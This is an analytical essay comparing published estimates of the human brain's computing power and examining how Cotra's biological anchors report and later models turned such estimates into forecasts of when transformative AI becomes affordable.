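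Neuroscientists' tools have improved greatly since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings of neural activity now capture about a hundred times as much data. Researchers have mapped every connection in several adult fruit fly brains. The cost of tracing a neuron and its connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original map of a roundworm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues call how much biological detail an emulation needs "a central, unresolved question". They say only experiments and modelling can settle whether an emulation must include details such as glia, particular proteins or chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons.

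### Uncertainty that better counting would not remove

The mechanistic range spans four orders of magnitude, with one from the number of synapses, one from the firing rate and two from the FLOP per spike. Neuroscientists know what they are trying to measure when they count synapses or record firing rates, so better measurements could narrow those two ranges. They might also shift them, since Carlsmith acknowledges that there may be more than 10¹⁵ synapses and that the average firing rate could be closer to 10 spikes per second if Lennie's energy calculation is off by one or two orders of magnitude.

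Unlike synapse counts and firing rates, the FLOP per spike can't be measured by looking at a synapse. It depends on how much of what happens there a model can leave out and still do the brain's job. Suppose neuroscientists knew exactly that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 3×10¹⁴ synapses, and that neurons fire 0.3 times per second on average, so that about 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second. The models discussed above would still give very different estimates of the brain's compute.

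| Model | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 1 FLOP for each spike at a synapse | 10¹⁴ |
| 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse | 10¹⁶ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 10¹⁷ |
| 1 FLOP for each synapse every millisecond | 3×10¹⁷ |
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network for each neuron | 2×10²¹ |

Estimates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude across models, while uncertainty in the counts changes the simplest model's result by only two orders of magnitude. The limit method is also sensitive to assumptions. Neuroscientists know the brain's power and temperature well, but the upper bound varies by a factor of 700 depending on how many bits an operation erases.

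Carlsmith applies the mechanistic method to a V100 chip to show that accurate counts are not enough without the right model of how the hardware computes. The chip has about 2×10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how chips work might assume 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high, and a more exact transistor count would not help.

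In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor, the 6502. They simulated the chip so they could observe and alter every part of it. They found interesting patterns, but the analyses did not explain how the chip processes information.

Disagreements about the right model also tend to last because experts start from different assumptions. Carlsmith found that some take simple models as the default and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start from the brain's full complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. When the evidence is thin, both groups can keep their positions. A new synapse count would not change either group's mind, since each would put it into its own formula.

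A simple model that behaved like a real brain across many situations would be better evidence, because it would show that the omitted details weren't needed for that behaviour. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious test, since it has only 302 neurons and its wiring diagram dates from 1986. In 2020 Carlsmith reported that no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Stephen Larson, who works on one such simulation, thought no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on the wiring diagram now reproduce specific behaviours. They propose collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, then testing which details a faithful emulation needs.

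## Published brain-compute estimates since the 1980s compared with one another

Nobody has measured the brain's compute, so we can only compare the published estimates with one another. If two ranges for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one of them misses the true value.

### Moravec's revisions

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, revised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started from the retina, whose edge and motion detection would take a computer about 10⁹ operations per second, and scaled up by the number of neurons to reach 10¹³. For *Robot*, in the late 1990s, he scaled up by volume instead, because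 neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

The estimate rose tenfold each time, and Moravec attributes both increases to a change in the method of calculation. The choice of scaling factor can change the estimate by more than the second revision did. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) gives the brain 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion against 100 million) but about 100,000 times the volume. Starting from 10⁹ for the retina, scaling by neuron count gives 10¹² for the brain, and scaling by volume gives 10¹⁴.

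Moravec used chess to check his estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that did the work of about 3×10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a fraction of 1/3,000 would imply about 10¹⁶ instructions per second for the brain.

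Moravec attached no range to any of the three figures, so nobody can score them for overconfidence. A range around the first would have needed to extend two orders of magnitude upward to include the last. Grace (2015) quotes Moravec as still giving 10¹⁴ in 2009.

### How often neurons fire

Most other authors count signals at synapses. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did this in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 signals per second at each to get 10¹⁶ signals per second. Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second in Edge's *The Singularity*, an interview from the early 2000s. He also said that a hundred trillion connections work at once, which implies 200 calculations per second at each.

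These rates are high for an average. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neurons in human recordings typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, though some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more during tasks. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) gives about 200 times a second as the maximum for a typical neuron. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI writer Jacob Cannell used a much lower rate of about half a signal per second at each synapse. He assumed one to ten operations per signal, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

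Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, went furthest in the other direction. Their model arranges neurons in spheres whose firing patterns store and process information. They count roughly one operation per synapse each time a neuron fires, or 1,000 to 10,000 per spike, and multiply by 86 billion neurons. They assume every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the most its recovery time between spikes allows, which gives 8.6×10¹⁶ to 1.72×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. With firing rates of 0.5 to 4 times a second, the same formula would give about 4×10¹³ to 3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

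Their abstract gives a still higher figure, 6.24×10¹⁸, from a second method that starts from the brain's memory:

FLOP/s = memory in bits / (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 seconds)

The formula uses 3 and 64 because each operation handles three 64-bit numbers, and 0.05 seconds because that is the period of a firing pattern. Ma and Guo estimate the memory at 7.5×10¹⁸ bytes by assuming that neurons can distinguish moments one Planck time apart, about 5×10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which is far shorter than any process in a cell. Their conservative memory estimate of 8.24×10¹⁵ bytes would lower the compute estimate to about 7×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They argue that the higher memory figure is reasonable because Landauer's principle would require only 2.37 watts for it, less than the roughly 3 watts the brain spends on computing and communication. However, the figure could meet this energy limit and still be far too high.

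### One to ten million FLOP per signal

The highest estimate among these authors is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They assume a typical number of signals, about 10¹⁴ per second, but allow 1 million to 10 million FLOP for each, where Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100.

More recordings could settle the disagreement over firing rates, but they can't tell anyone how many FLOP a signal is worth.

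Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also present Carlsmith's range as 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. Carlsmith did mention both numbers, but his range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Starting the range at 10¹⁵, the middle of Carlsmith's actual range, makes 10²⁰ look less extreme than it is.

### Borrowed figures

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders derived their figure by raising the estimates of Carlsmith and of Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, by three orders of magnitude and then by two more.

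Other papers use Carlsmith's figure more directly. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, raises it by one to two orders of magnitude and allows for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain to estimate how many mind-like AI systems future chips could run. Neither includes new work on the brain, so the three figures are not independent estimates.

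Some of the older estimates are also related. Besides counting synapses, Merkle scaled up from the retina and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second, which he described as "in good agreement" with Moravec's estimate. Both started from the million fibres of the optic nerve and allowed about 100 operations for each detection, but Moravec assumed the retina repeats this work 10 times a second and Merkle assumed 100. Merkle also cites Moravec's book and thanks him for comments.

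AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* bases its estimate on comparing communication in brains and in supercomputers. This avoids assuming how much arithmetic a signal requires, but the result still depends on the number of signals, which AI Impacts estimates at 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴ per second.

The table leaves out Epoch AI and Shiller because their figures come from Carlsmith. Moravec counted instructions, Merkle counted synapse operations and Kurzweil counted calculations, all of which the table treats as FLOP.

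| Year | Author | Method | Figure (FLOP/s) | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moravec | Switching operations | 10¹² | none |
| 1988 | Moravec | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | none |
| 1989 | Merkle | Synapses, retina and energy | none singled out | 10¹³–10¹⁶ |
| 1998 | Moravec | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | none |
| Early 2000s | Kurzweil | Connections × 200 per second | 2×10¹⁶ | none |
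| 2015 | AI Impacts | Signal traffic | none singled out | 9×10¹⁵–3.4×10¹⁷ |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | Four methods | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| 2022 | Cannell | Synapses × 0.5 per second | none singled out | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
| 2023 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Earlier estimates, raised | none singled out | 10²⁰–10²¹ |
| 2025 | Ma and Guo | Neurons at peak firing rate | 6.24×10¹⁸ (second method) | 8.6×10¹⁶–1.72×10¹⁸ |
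| 2026 | Sharma | Reading of the literature | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵–10¹⁷ |

The last row comes from Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which estimates how much machine thinking a civilization's energy supply could support, using the brain as a unit.

### How often the ranges contain other authors' figures

Seven of these authors gave a range, which can be tested against the other authors' central figures. An author's central figure is the one they named or, if they named none, the midpoint of their range on a logarithmic scale. For Ma and Guo, it is the midpoint of the range from their first method, and for Moravec, the last of his three figures. Adding Moravec and Kurzweil makes nine central figures, so each range can be checked against eight from other authors.

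| Range | Width in orders of magnitude | Other central figures inside (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 4 | 6 |
| Merkle | 3 | 4 |
| Sharma | 2 | 3 |
| AI Impacts | 1.6 | 2 |
| Ma and Guo | 1.3 | 0 |
| Cannell | 1 | 3 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 1 | 0 |

The ranges contain another author's figure in 18 of 56 comparisons (32%). Four of those 18 count only because the figure falls exactly on the edge of the range.

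Even well-calibrated ranges would not always contain another author's central figure, because that figure has its own error. If everyone gave independent 68% ranges of equal width and errors followed the bell curve, a range would contain another author's central figure about 52% of the time. For 90% ranges, the share would be about 75%. The authors attached no probabilities to their ranges, so this is only a rough benchmark, but 32% is well below both.

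Leaving out the estimates by Ma and Guo and by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would raise the share to 18 of 30, or 60%. That would make the remaining ranges look about as reliable as 68% ranges should, but only by dropping the results that disagreed most, as the compilers of physical constants did. Several of the remaining estimates also share inputs, so they agree more often than independent estimates would.

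### Reasons given for one order of magnitude

Sharma, Merkle and Cannell each suggest that some figure is good to within about a factor of ten, for different reasons.

Sharma takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as the central value because published estimates run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and calls one order of magnitude either way the minimum uncertainty. One of the two works cited for this range is Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for brain emulation. But AI Impacts reports that the three levels of detail the roadmap's workshop participants found most plausible would need 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Sharma explains that counting only signals at synapses gives the low end. Adding processing in dendrites and then slower chemical and glial signals raises the estimate by orders of magnitude, and Sharma's explanation includes no reason to stop at 10¹⁷. Sharma calls the figure a rough yardstick and does not claim that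 this many FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

Merkle claimed this accuracy only for an upper bound based on energy. Moving a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules, so a brain using 10 watts can move impulses at most 2×10¹⁵ millimetres per second. Merkle thought this bound was unlikely to be off by more than an order of magnitude, because most of the simplifications made it too high. Converting millimetres into synapse operations is much less reliable. Merkle reasoned that a person recognizes an image in about 100 milliseconds, enough time for at most 100 synapses in a row, while the signal travels about 100 millimetres. That gives one synapse per millimetre, but only along a single path through the brain, and each neuron's fibre branches to thousands of synapses. Merkle's final range also starts at 10¹³, although the retina method gave values as low as 10¹².

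Cannell writes that there is "not room for many OOM [orders of magnitude] uncertainty". Cannell argues that a synapse doing a multiplication at 8-bit precision would need about 100,000 charged particles, which is close to the number that cross the membrane during a typical signal. Across the whole brain, this would take 0.1 to 1 watt, which the brain can supply. The match shows that a synapse could do about one multiplication per signal, but not that a computer could replace the synapse with a single multiplication, or that the brain makes good use of every one.

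### Agreement near 10¹⁵

Zanichelli and colleagues give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which together receive 5×10¹³ to 4×10¹⁵ signals per second if each receives 0.5 to 4. Anyone who uses these inputs and allows one FLOP per signal will get a figure near 10¹⁵. The estimates therefore agree mostly because they use similar counts and the same simple model of the neuron. If a signal needed 1,000 FLOP, all of them would be too low by a factor of 1,000. Similarly, six methods once agreed on a wrong Planck constant because they relied on the same wrong value for the electron's charge.

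Moravec's retina estimate is better evidence because it starts from a task that computers can do and assumes nothing about synapses. Its result of 10¹⁴ only weakly supports simple models of the neuron, because the choice of scaling factor alone can change the answer a hundredfold and because Carlsmith got 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ from newer models of the retina.

### Disagreement between answers to different questions

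The estimates of 10¹⁴, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ could all be correct, because they are for different things. Moravec estimates the compute needed by efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. This works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec says is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Ma and Guo estimate the most the brain could compute, with every neuron firing as fast as it can. Sandberg and Bostrom's highest figures are for copying a brain's chemistry.

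Yudkowsky argues that the compute needed for human-level intelligence falls as people learn more about how to build minds. He is confident that a mind could run on fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use. Chips can do a billion steps in a row each second, while neurons manage perhaps 100 or 200 and have to work in parallel, and a fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one more easily than the reverse. Exact arithmetic can imitate noisy operations with less computation than noisy parts need to do exact arithmetic. He also thinks evolution is unlikely to have found a nearly optimal design for something as complicated and recent as general intelligence. If so, even a perfect count of the brain's operations would give only an upper limit on the compute needed.

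Yudkowsky and Cannell also disagree about how energy-efficient the brain's hardware is. Yudkowsky estimates that it is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows, while Cannell estimates that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit. Part of the gap arises because they define the limit differently. Cannell argues that the usual Landauer minimum applies only to switches too slow or unreliable to be useful, and adds to it the energy needed for reliable signals and wiring.

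Differences in the question asked don't explain every gap, though. Cannell, like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, uses a brain-compute estimate to judge when computers could run an AI with human abilities. The midpoints of their ranges are six orders of magnitude apart, and each range extends only half an order of magnitude either side. If these are 68% ranges, the gap is about 8.5 times their combined uncertainty, which is larger than all but the worst disagreements between physics laboratories. At least one of the ranges is far too narrow.

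## How training-requirement estimates for human-level AI were built

Forecasting when human-level AI will be affordable requires an estimate of training computation as well as the brain's FLOP/s, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. The simplest estimate treats growing up as the brain's training. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, multiplies Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain by the roughly 10⁹ seconds in 32 years to get 10²⁴ FLOP.

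10²⁴ FLOP is only about ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. If that were enough, AI companies would soon have reached human-level AI almost by accident. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy therefore gave this estimate little weight and looked for others.

### Anchors from a lifetime, from evolution and from the genome

Cotra's September 2020 report estimates when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, using 2020 methods and any later improvements. It has six biological anchors, each a different guess at the FLOP required. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

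The first estimate starts from the computation a human brain does over a lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised it well above that figure because designed machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because nobody had yet built transformative AI with that much compute. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report gives the final median as about 10²⁸ FLOP. That is a 10,000-fold increase, equal to the ratio between the top and bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

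The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Astral Codex Ten gives the inputs as 10¹⁶ seconds, 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal, which multiply to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The last figure is for a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that the calculation can leave out all other animals.

For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed that a model needs only as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as the human genome has bytes. Three billion letters at two bits each make 7.5×10⁸ bytes. She also assumed that running the model takes about as much compute as the brain uses and that training tasks are very long, and got a median of about 10³³ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten objects that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, so genome size is a poor guide to intelligence.

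### Anchors from neural networks

The other three anchors receive most of the weight. They start from a neural network that uses about as much compute as a brain, and apply what researchers knew in 2020 about how the compute needed for training grows with network size.

1. Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the median for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶ for an AI. She also widened the standard deviation by two orders of magnitude, because the evidence for the conversion was weak. Part of it was a judgement that AlphaStar, which uses about as much compute as a honeybee's brain, seemed about as sophisticated as a honeybee.
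2. A model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have roughly 3×10¹⁴ parameters, if each contributes 1 to 100 FLOP per run and the model runs between 0.1 and 10 times a second.
3. The number of training examples grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Cotra's median was that it grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 10¹³ examples.
4. Each example takes some amount of the model's time, called the effective horizon, or H. This is how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement.

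Cotra measured H in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person does in a second, or three to four words for a reader. Multiplying the steps gives:

training FLOP = 10¹³ examples × H seconds × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second = H × 10²⁹

Cotra worked with full distributions instead of medians, and hers centre on H × 10³⁰, where H is an unknown horizon length. A model that learns to write a book by writing good next sentences needs a short horizon, while one that learns only from judgements of finished books needs a very long one. She therefore split the possible values of H into three anchors and treated every order of magnitude within each as equally likely. Epoch AI reports that she considered H the largest source of uncertainty.

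This calculation magnifies any error in the brain estimate. If the estimate is ten times higher, the model takes ten times as much compute to run and has ten times the parameters, so it needs about 6.3 times as many examples (10 to the power 0.8). Training then takes 63 times as much compute. By this rule, Carlsmith's four orders of magnitude of uncertainty become about seven.

### One distribution from six

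| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain running for 32 years | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
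| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI and the weights from Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI lists a weight of 15% for short and 20% for long, the reverse of Astral Codex Ten's figures.

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the way to train a transformative AI with the least compute. She multiplied each anchor's distribution by its weight and added the results. Treating each anchor as a single number gives a rough median. Starting from the lowest requirement in the table, the cumulative weights are 5%, 25%, 35% and 65%, so the median falls in the medium-horizon anchor, near 3×10³⁴ FLOP. It stays there if the weights of the short- and long-horizon anchors are swapped.

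The resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). People who estimated physical constants and gene counts mostly erred by publishing narrow ranges, and this distribution is not narrow. But Cotra weighted the six methods by judgement, so the probabilities reflect her opinion of them, and no past record shows how often such opinions are right.

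### From FLOP to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 3×10³⁴ FLOP would have cost about $3×10¹⁷, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra assumed that three trends would close the gap.

| Trend | Starting point | Rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 2020 methods | Requirement halves every 2–3 years | 10-fold to 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor |
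| Cheaper hardware | 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 | Price halves every 2.5 years | About a million-fold |
| More spending | $1 billion on one run in 2025 | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest country's GDP |

By 2040, spending would be about $180 billion and a dollar would buy 256 times as much computation, so the largest run would be about 5×10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, it would have fallen from 3×10³⁴ to about 10³² FLOP by then, still some 25 times more than the largest run. At constant rates, the largest run would meet the requirement around 2045. The date is later in Cotra's model because its curves flatten as they approach their limits and some anchors allow little algorithmic progress.

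Cotra's full calculation covers every possible training requirement and gives the probability that somebody can afford to meet it by a given year. That probability is 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 and thought it could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

Because available compute grows exponentially, these dates differ less than the compute requirements behind them. At Cotra's rates, before any limits apply, available compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that four of the six anchors give dates within twenty years of 2050, though the median requirements differ by a factor of 10¹³. Agreement among the dates is therefore weak evidence that any of the requirements is right.

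### Two revisions

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040. She put the probability of its arrival by 2036 at 35%, up from 15% two years earlier, and the probability by 2050 at 60%.

Most of the change came from Cotra revising what the AI would need to do. She had pictured an AI able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because AI could then speed up its own development. Automating one field should take a smaller model and shorter training tasks. She also found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, an error that the report's uncertainty about the future did not cover.

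The new median was well inside the old range, so the revision alone doesn't show that the 2020 forecast was overconfident. But Cotra's range also narrowed, with the rise from 10% to 60% probability taking about 24 years instead of about 32. She described social pressure to stay near her old figure, because a large change would make her earlier work look unreasonable, and to move away from it, because most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon. Physicists whose results cluster near accepted values face similar pressures.

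In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that includes the feedback Cotra had left out. He assumed, in line with her report, that an AI able to do all cognitive work would take about 10³⁶ FLOP to train, and that one able to do 20% of it would take 10³². In the model, each time a training run gets large enough to automate more tasks, AI takes them over and people move to the rest. Once AI can do 6% of tasks, investors notice and spending jumps. AI also does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes the next training run larger and more efficient. Under Davidson's best guesses, AI goes from doing 20% of cognitive work to doing all of it in about three and a half years.

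According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson kept Cotra's view of the training requirement, so the ten-year shift came from how fast he expected compute and algorithms to improve.

Davidson's model computes the difficulty of the easiest tasks from the gap between 20% and full automation. As a result, if a user makes full automation a thousand times harder and leaves 20% automation unchanged, the easiest tasks become easier, and the jump in investment arrives about two and a half years sooner. Ranges on the model's inputs would not reveal this problem.

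### Whether biological anchors can work at all

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach. Moravec had forecast in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach his estimate for the brain, 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had not counted the computation needed for training. Cotra did, but Yudkowsky thought this fixed only one instance of a deeper mistake. Computers use energy so differently from brains that nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, the power the brain runs on. Yudkowsky expected computers and brains to differ just as much in how they use computation.

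He also doubted that progress in algorithms could be described as a steady halving of the compute needed. At Cotra's rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so 2006 methods with 50 times the compute should match any 2021 system, which he thought absurd. Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs gives both sides some support. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, which looks like steady progress. But the old programs could not reach 2015 strength with any practical amount of compute. Cotra needed the multiplier for an ability that no AI had yet reached, which is the second, harder case.

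Finally, Yudkowsky argued that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away, a pattern called Platt's law, and that a 2020 report's forecast of 2050 fits the pattern suspiciously well.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, argued that Platt's law fitted past forecasts less well than Yudkowsky claimed. He noted that people who used Cotra's report had reached median timelines ranging from under 15 years to his own 40. He also considered Moravec's forecast impressive for its time, since the usual alternative was to assume that human-level AI was nowhere near.

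Karnofsky's main reply was that the report estimates when one expensive method of building transformative AI would become affordable, and doesn't predict how people will build it. By then, he argued, somebody will have used that method or found a cheaper one, so he read the dates as a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the expensive method works. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT, the design behind OpenAI's language models, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, the 2020 version. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design probably would work.

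The dispute makes the forecast harder to judge. Early arrival of AI would be consistent with an upper limit, but the earlier AI arrives, the worse a median of 2052 looks. Cotra thought the method would tend to give dates that were too late, but she adjusted for obstacles it ignored and called the result a rough central estimate. Yudkowsky thought her dates were too late because he expected better methods to move the requirement away from evolution's total and towards that of a single brain.

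### Whether one or two inputs decide the date

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the detail in Cotra's report hid a simple assumption, that compute would keep getting cheaper. If it does, someone will eventually be able to afford even enough compute to rerun evolution. In Nostalgebraist's figures, about three more orders of magnitude of compute raise the model's probability from 34% to 52%, and about another four raise it to 78%, Cotra's figure for 2100. That is roughly six percentage points per order of magnitude, about what one would expect if the requirement were spread over 20 orders of magnitude.

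Astral Codex Ten replied in 2026 that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful given this one. Its 2022 essay had also tested the model by changing several inputs at once, including the weights, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This test was weaker than it looks because some of the changes offset each other. The essay assumed that hardware prices halve more slowly, every 3.5 years, but that better algorithms halve the compute needed more quickly, every 1.5 years. Together, these two changes made progress slightly faster than in Cotra's version, so most of the delay must have come from other changes, such as a tenfold cut in maximum spending.

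*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* compares Cotra's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament. It finds that disagreement over how fast compute gets cheaper accounts for much of the difference in the model's output, which supports Nostalgebraist's argument.

Nostalgebraist praised Cotra's openness but also thought "she spent time on the wrong things". Cotra spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement, and wrote that of the four main components she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her estimate of that progress came mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to 2–3 years because researchers can optimize directly for a simple benchmark, and told readers that they might reasonably choose differently.

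### Fixed values in place of distributions

Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident. Cotra used a probability distribution for the training requirement but single values for how fast hardware prices fall and algorithms improve, so the final probabilities did not reflect uncertainty about those rates.

On the evidence available in 2020, hardware prices had recently been halving every three to four years, slower than the 2.5 years Cotra assumed, and algorithmic progress might halve the compute requirement every 16 months or every three years. Over the twenty years to 2040, the fast values (2.5 years for hardware and 16 months for algorithms) give about 10⁷ times as much effective compute per dollar, while the slow values (3.5 and 3 years) give about 5,000 times as much. The gap is a little over three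 orders of magnitude, or about eight years of progress at Cotra's rates.

In Cotra's defence, she published the model as a spreadsheet and a program so that readers could enter their own values, and she gave 2040 and 2080 as the limits for a plausible median. Those limits reflect uncertainty about the inputs, but the headline probabilities of 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052 don't include it.

Three orders of magnitude would add little to the width of a distribution that already spans 20. A wrong growth rate is a greater danger because it would move the dates for all six anchors in the same direction. Cotra's anchors differ in almost everything else, but they share the same growth rates, much as Birge's six methods for the Planck constant shared one value for the electron's charge.

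## What AI systems built since 2020 show about the estimates

We can now check part of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts by comparing the rates of change they assumed for AI spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms with what has happened over the past six years. Their estimates of training requirements are harder to check, because nobody has yet built an AI with the abilities they had in mind.

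Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures progress in effective compute, which is the FLOP used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If better algorithms mean that a given ability now takes a tenth of the compute it took in 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Cotra's model uses the same quantity.

### Spending, chip prices and longer training runs

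Cotra's forecast for the largest training run of 2025 was close. She assumed that a company would spend $1 billion on one run that year and that a dollar would buy 4×10¹⁷ FLOP, four times as much as in 2020, which gives a run of 4×10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, so Cotra correctly forecast that the compute used in the largest runs would grow several thousandfold.

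She was partly lucky, because two errors offset each other. Companies spent less on a single training run than she expected, but each dollar bought more compute. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If Grok 4 cost $500 million to train, each dollar bought 10¹⁸ FLOP, two and a half times her figure for 2025.

The yearly growth rates compare as follows. The observed rates for spending and chip prices come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

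| Input | Cotra's yearly growth | Observed yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on one run | 1.4× after 2025 | 3.5× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.5× since 2023 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3× in the most cited estimate |

The observed rates for spending and chip prices multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020 that Epoch AI reports.

Developers also trained their models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Compute grew about fivefold a year, and a third of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, is about 1.7× a year. Astral Codex Ten lists run length as a factor that Cotra and Davidson left out. But if spending means the cost of chip time, it already covers longer runs, because a run twice as long uses twice as many chip-hours. Run length matters more for the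 future, since runs can't keep getting longer at that rate. Epoch AI expects compute to grow more slowly after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

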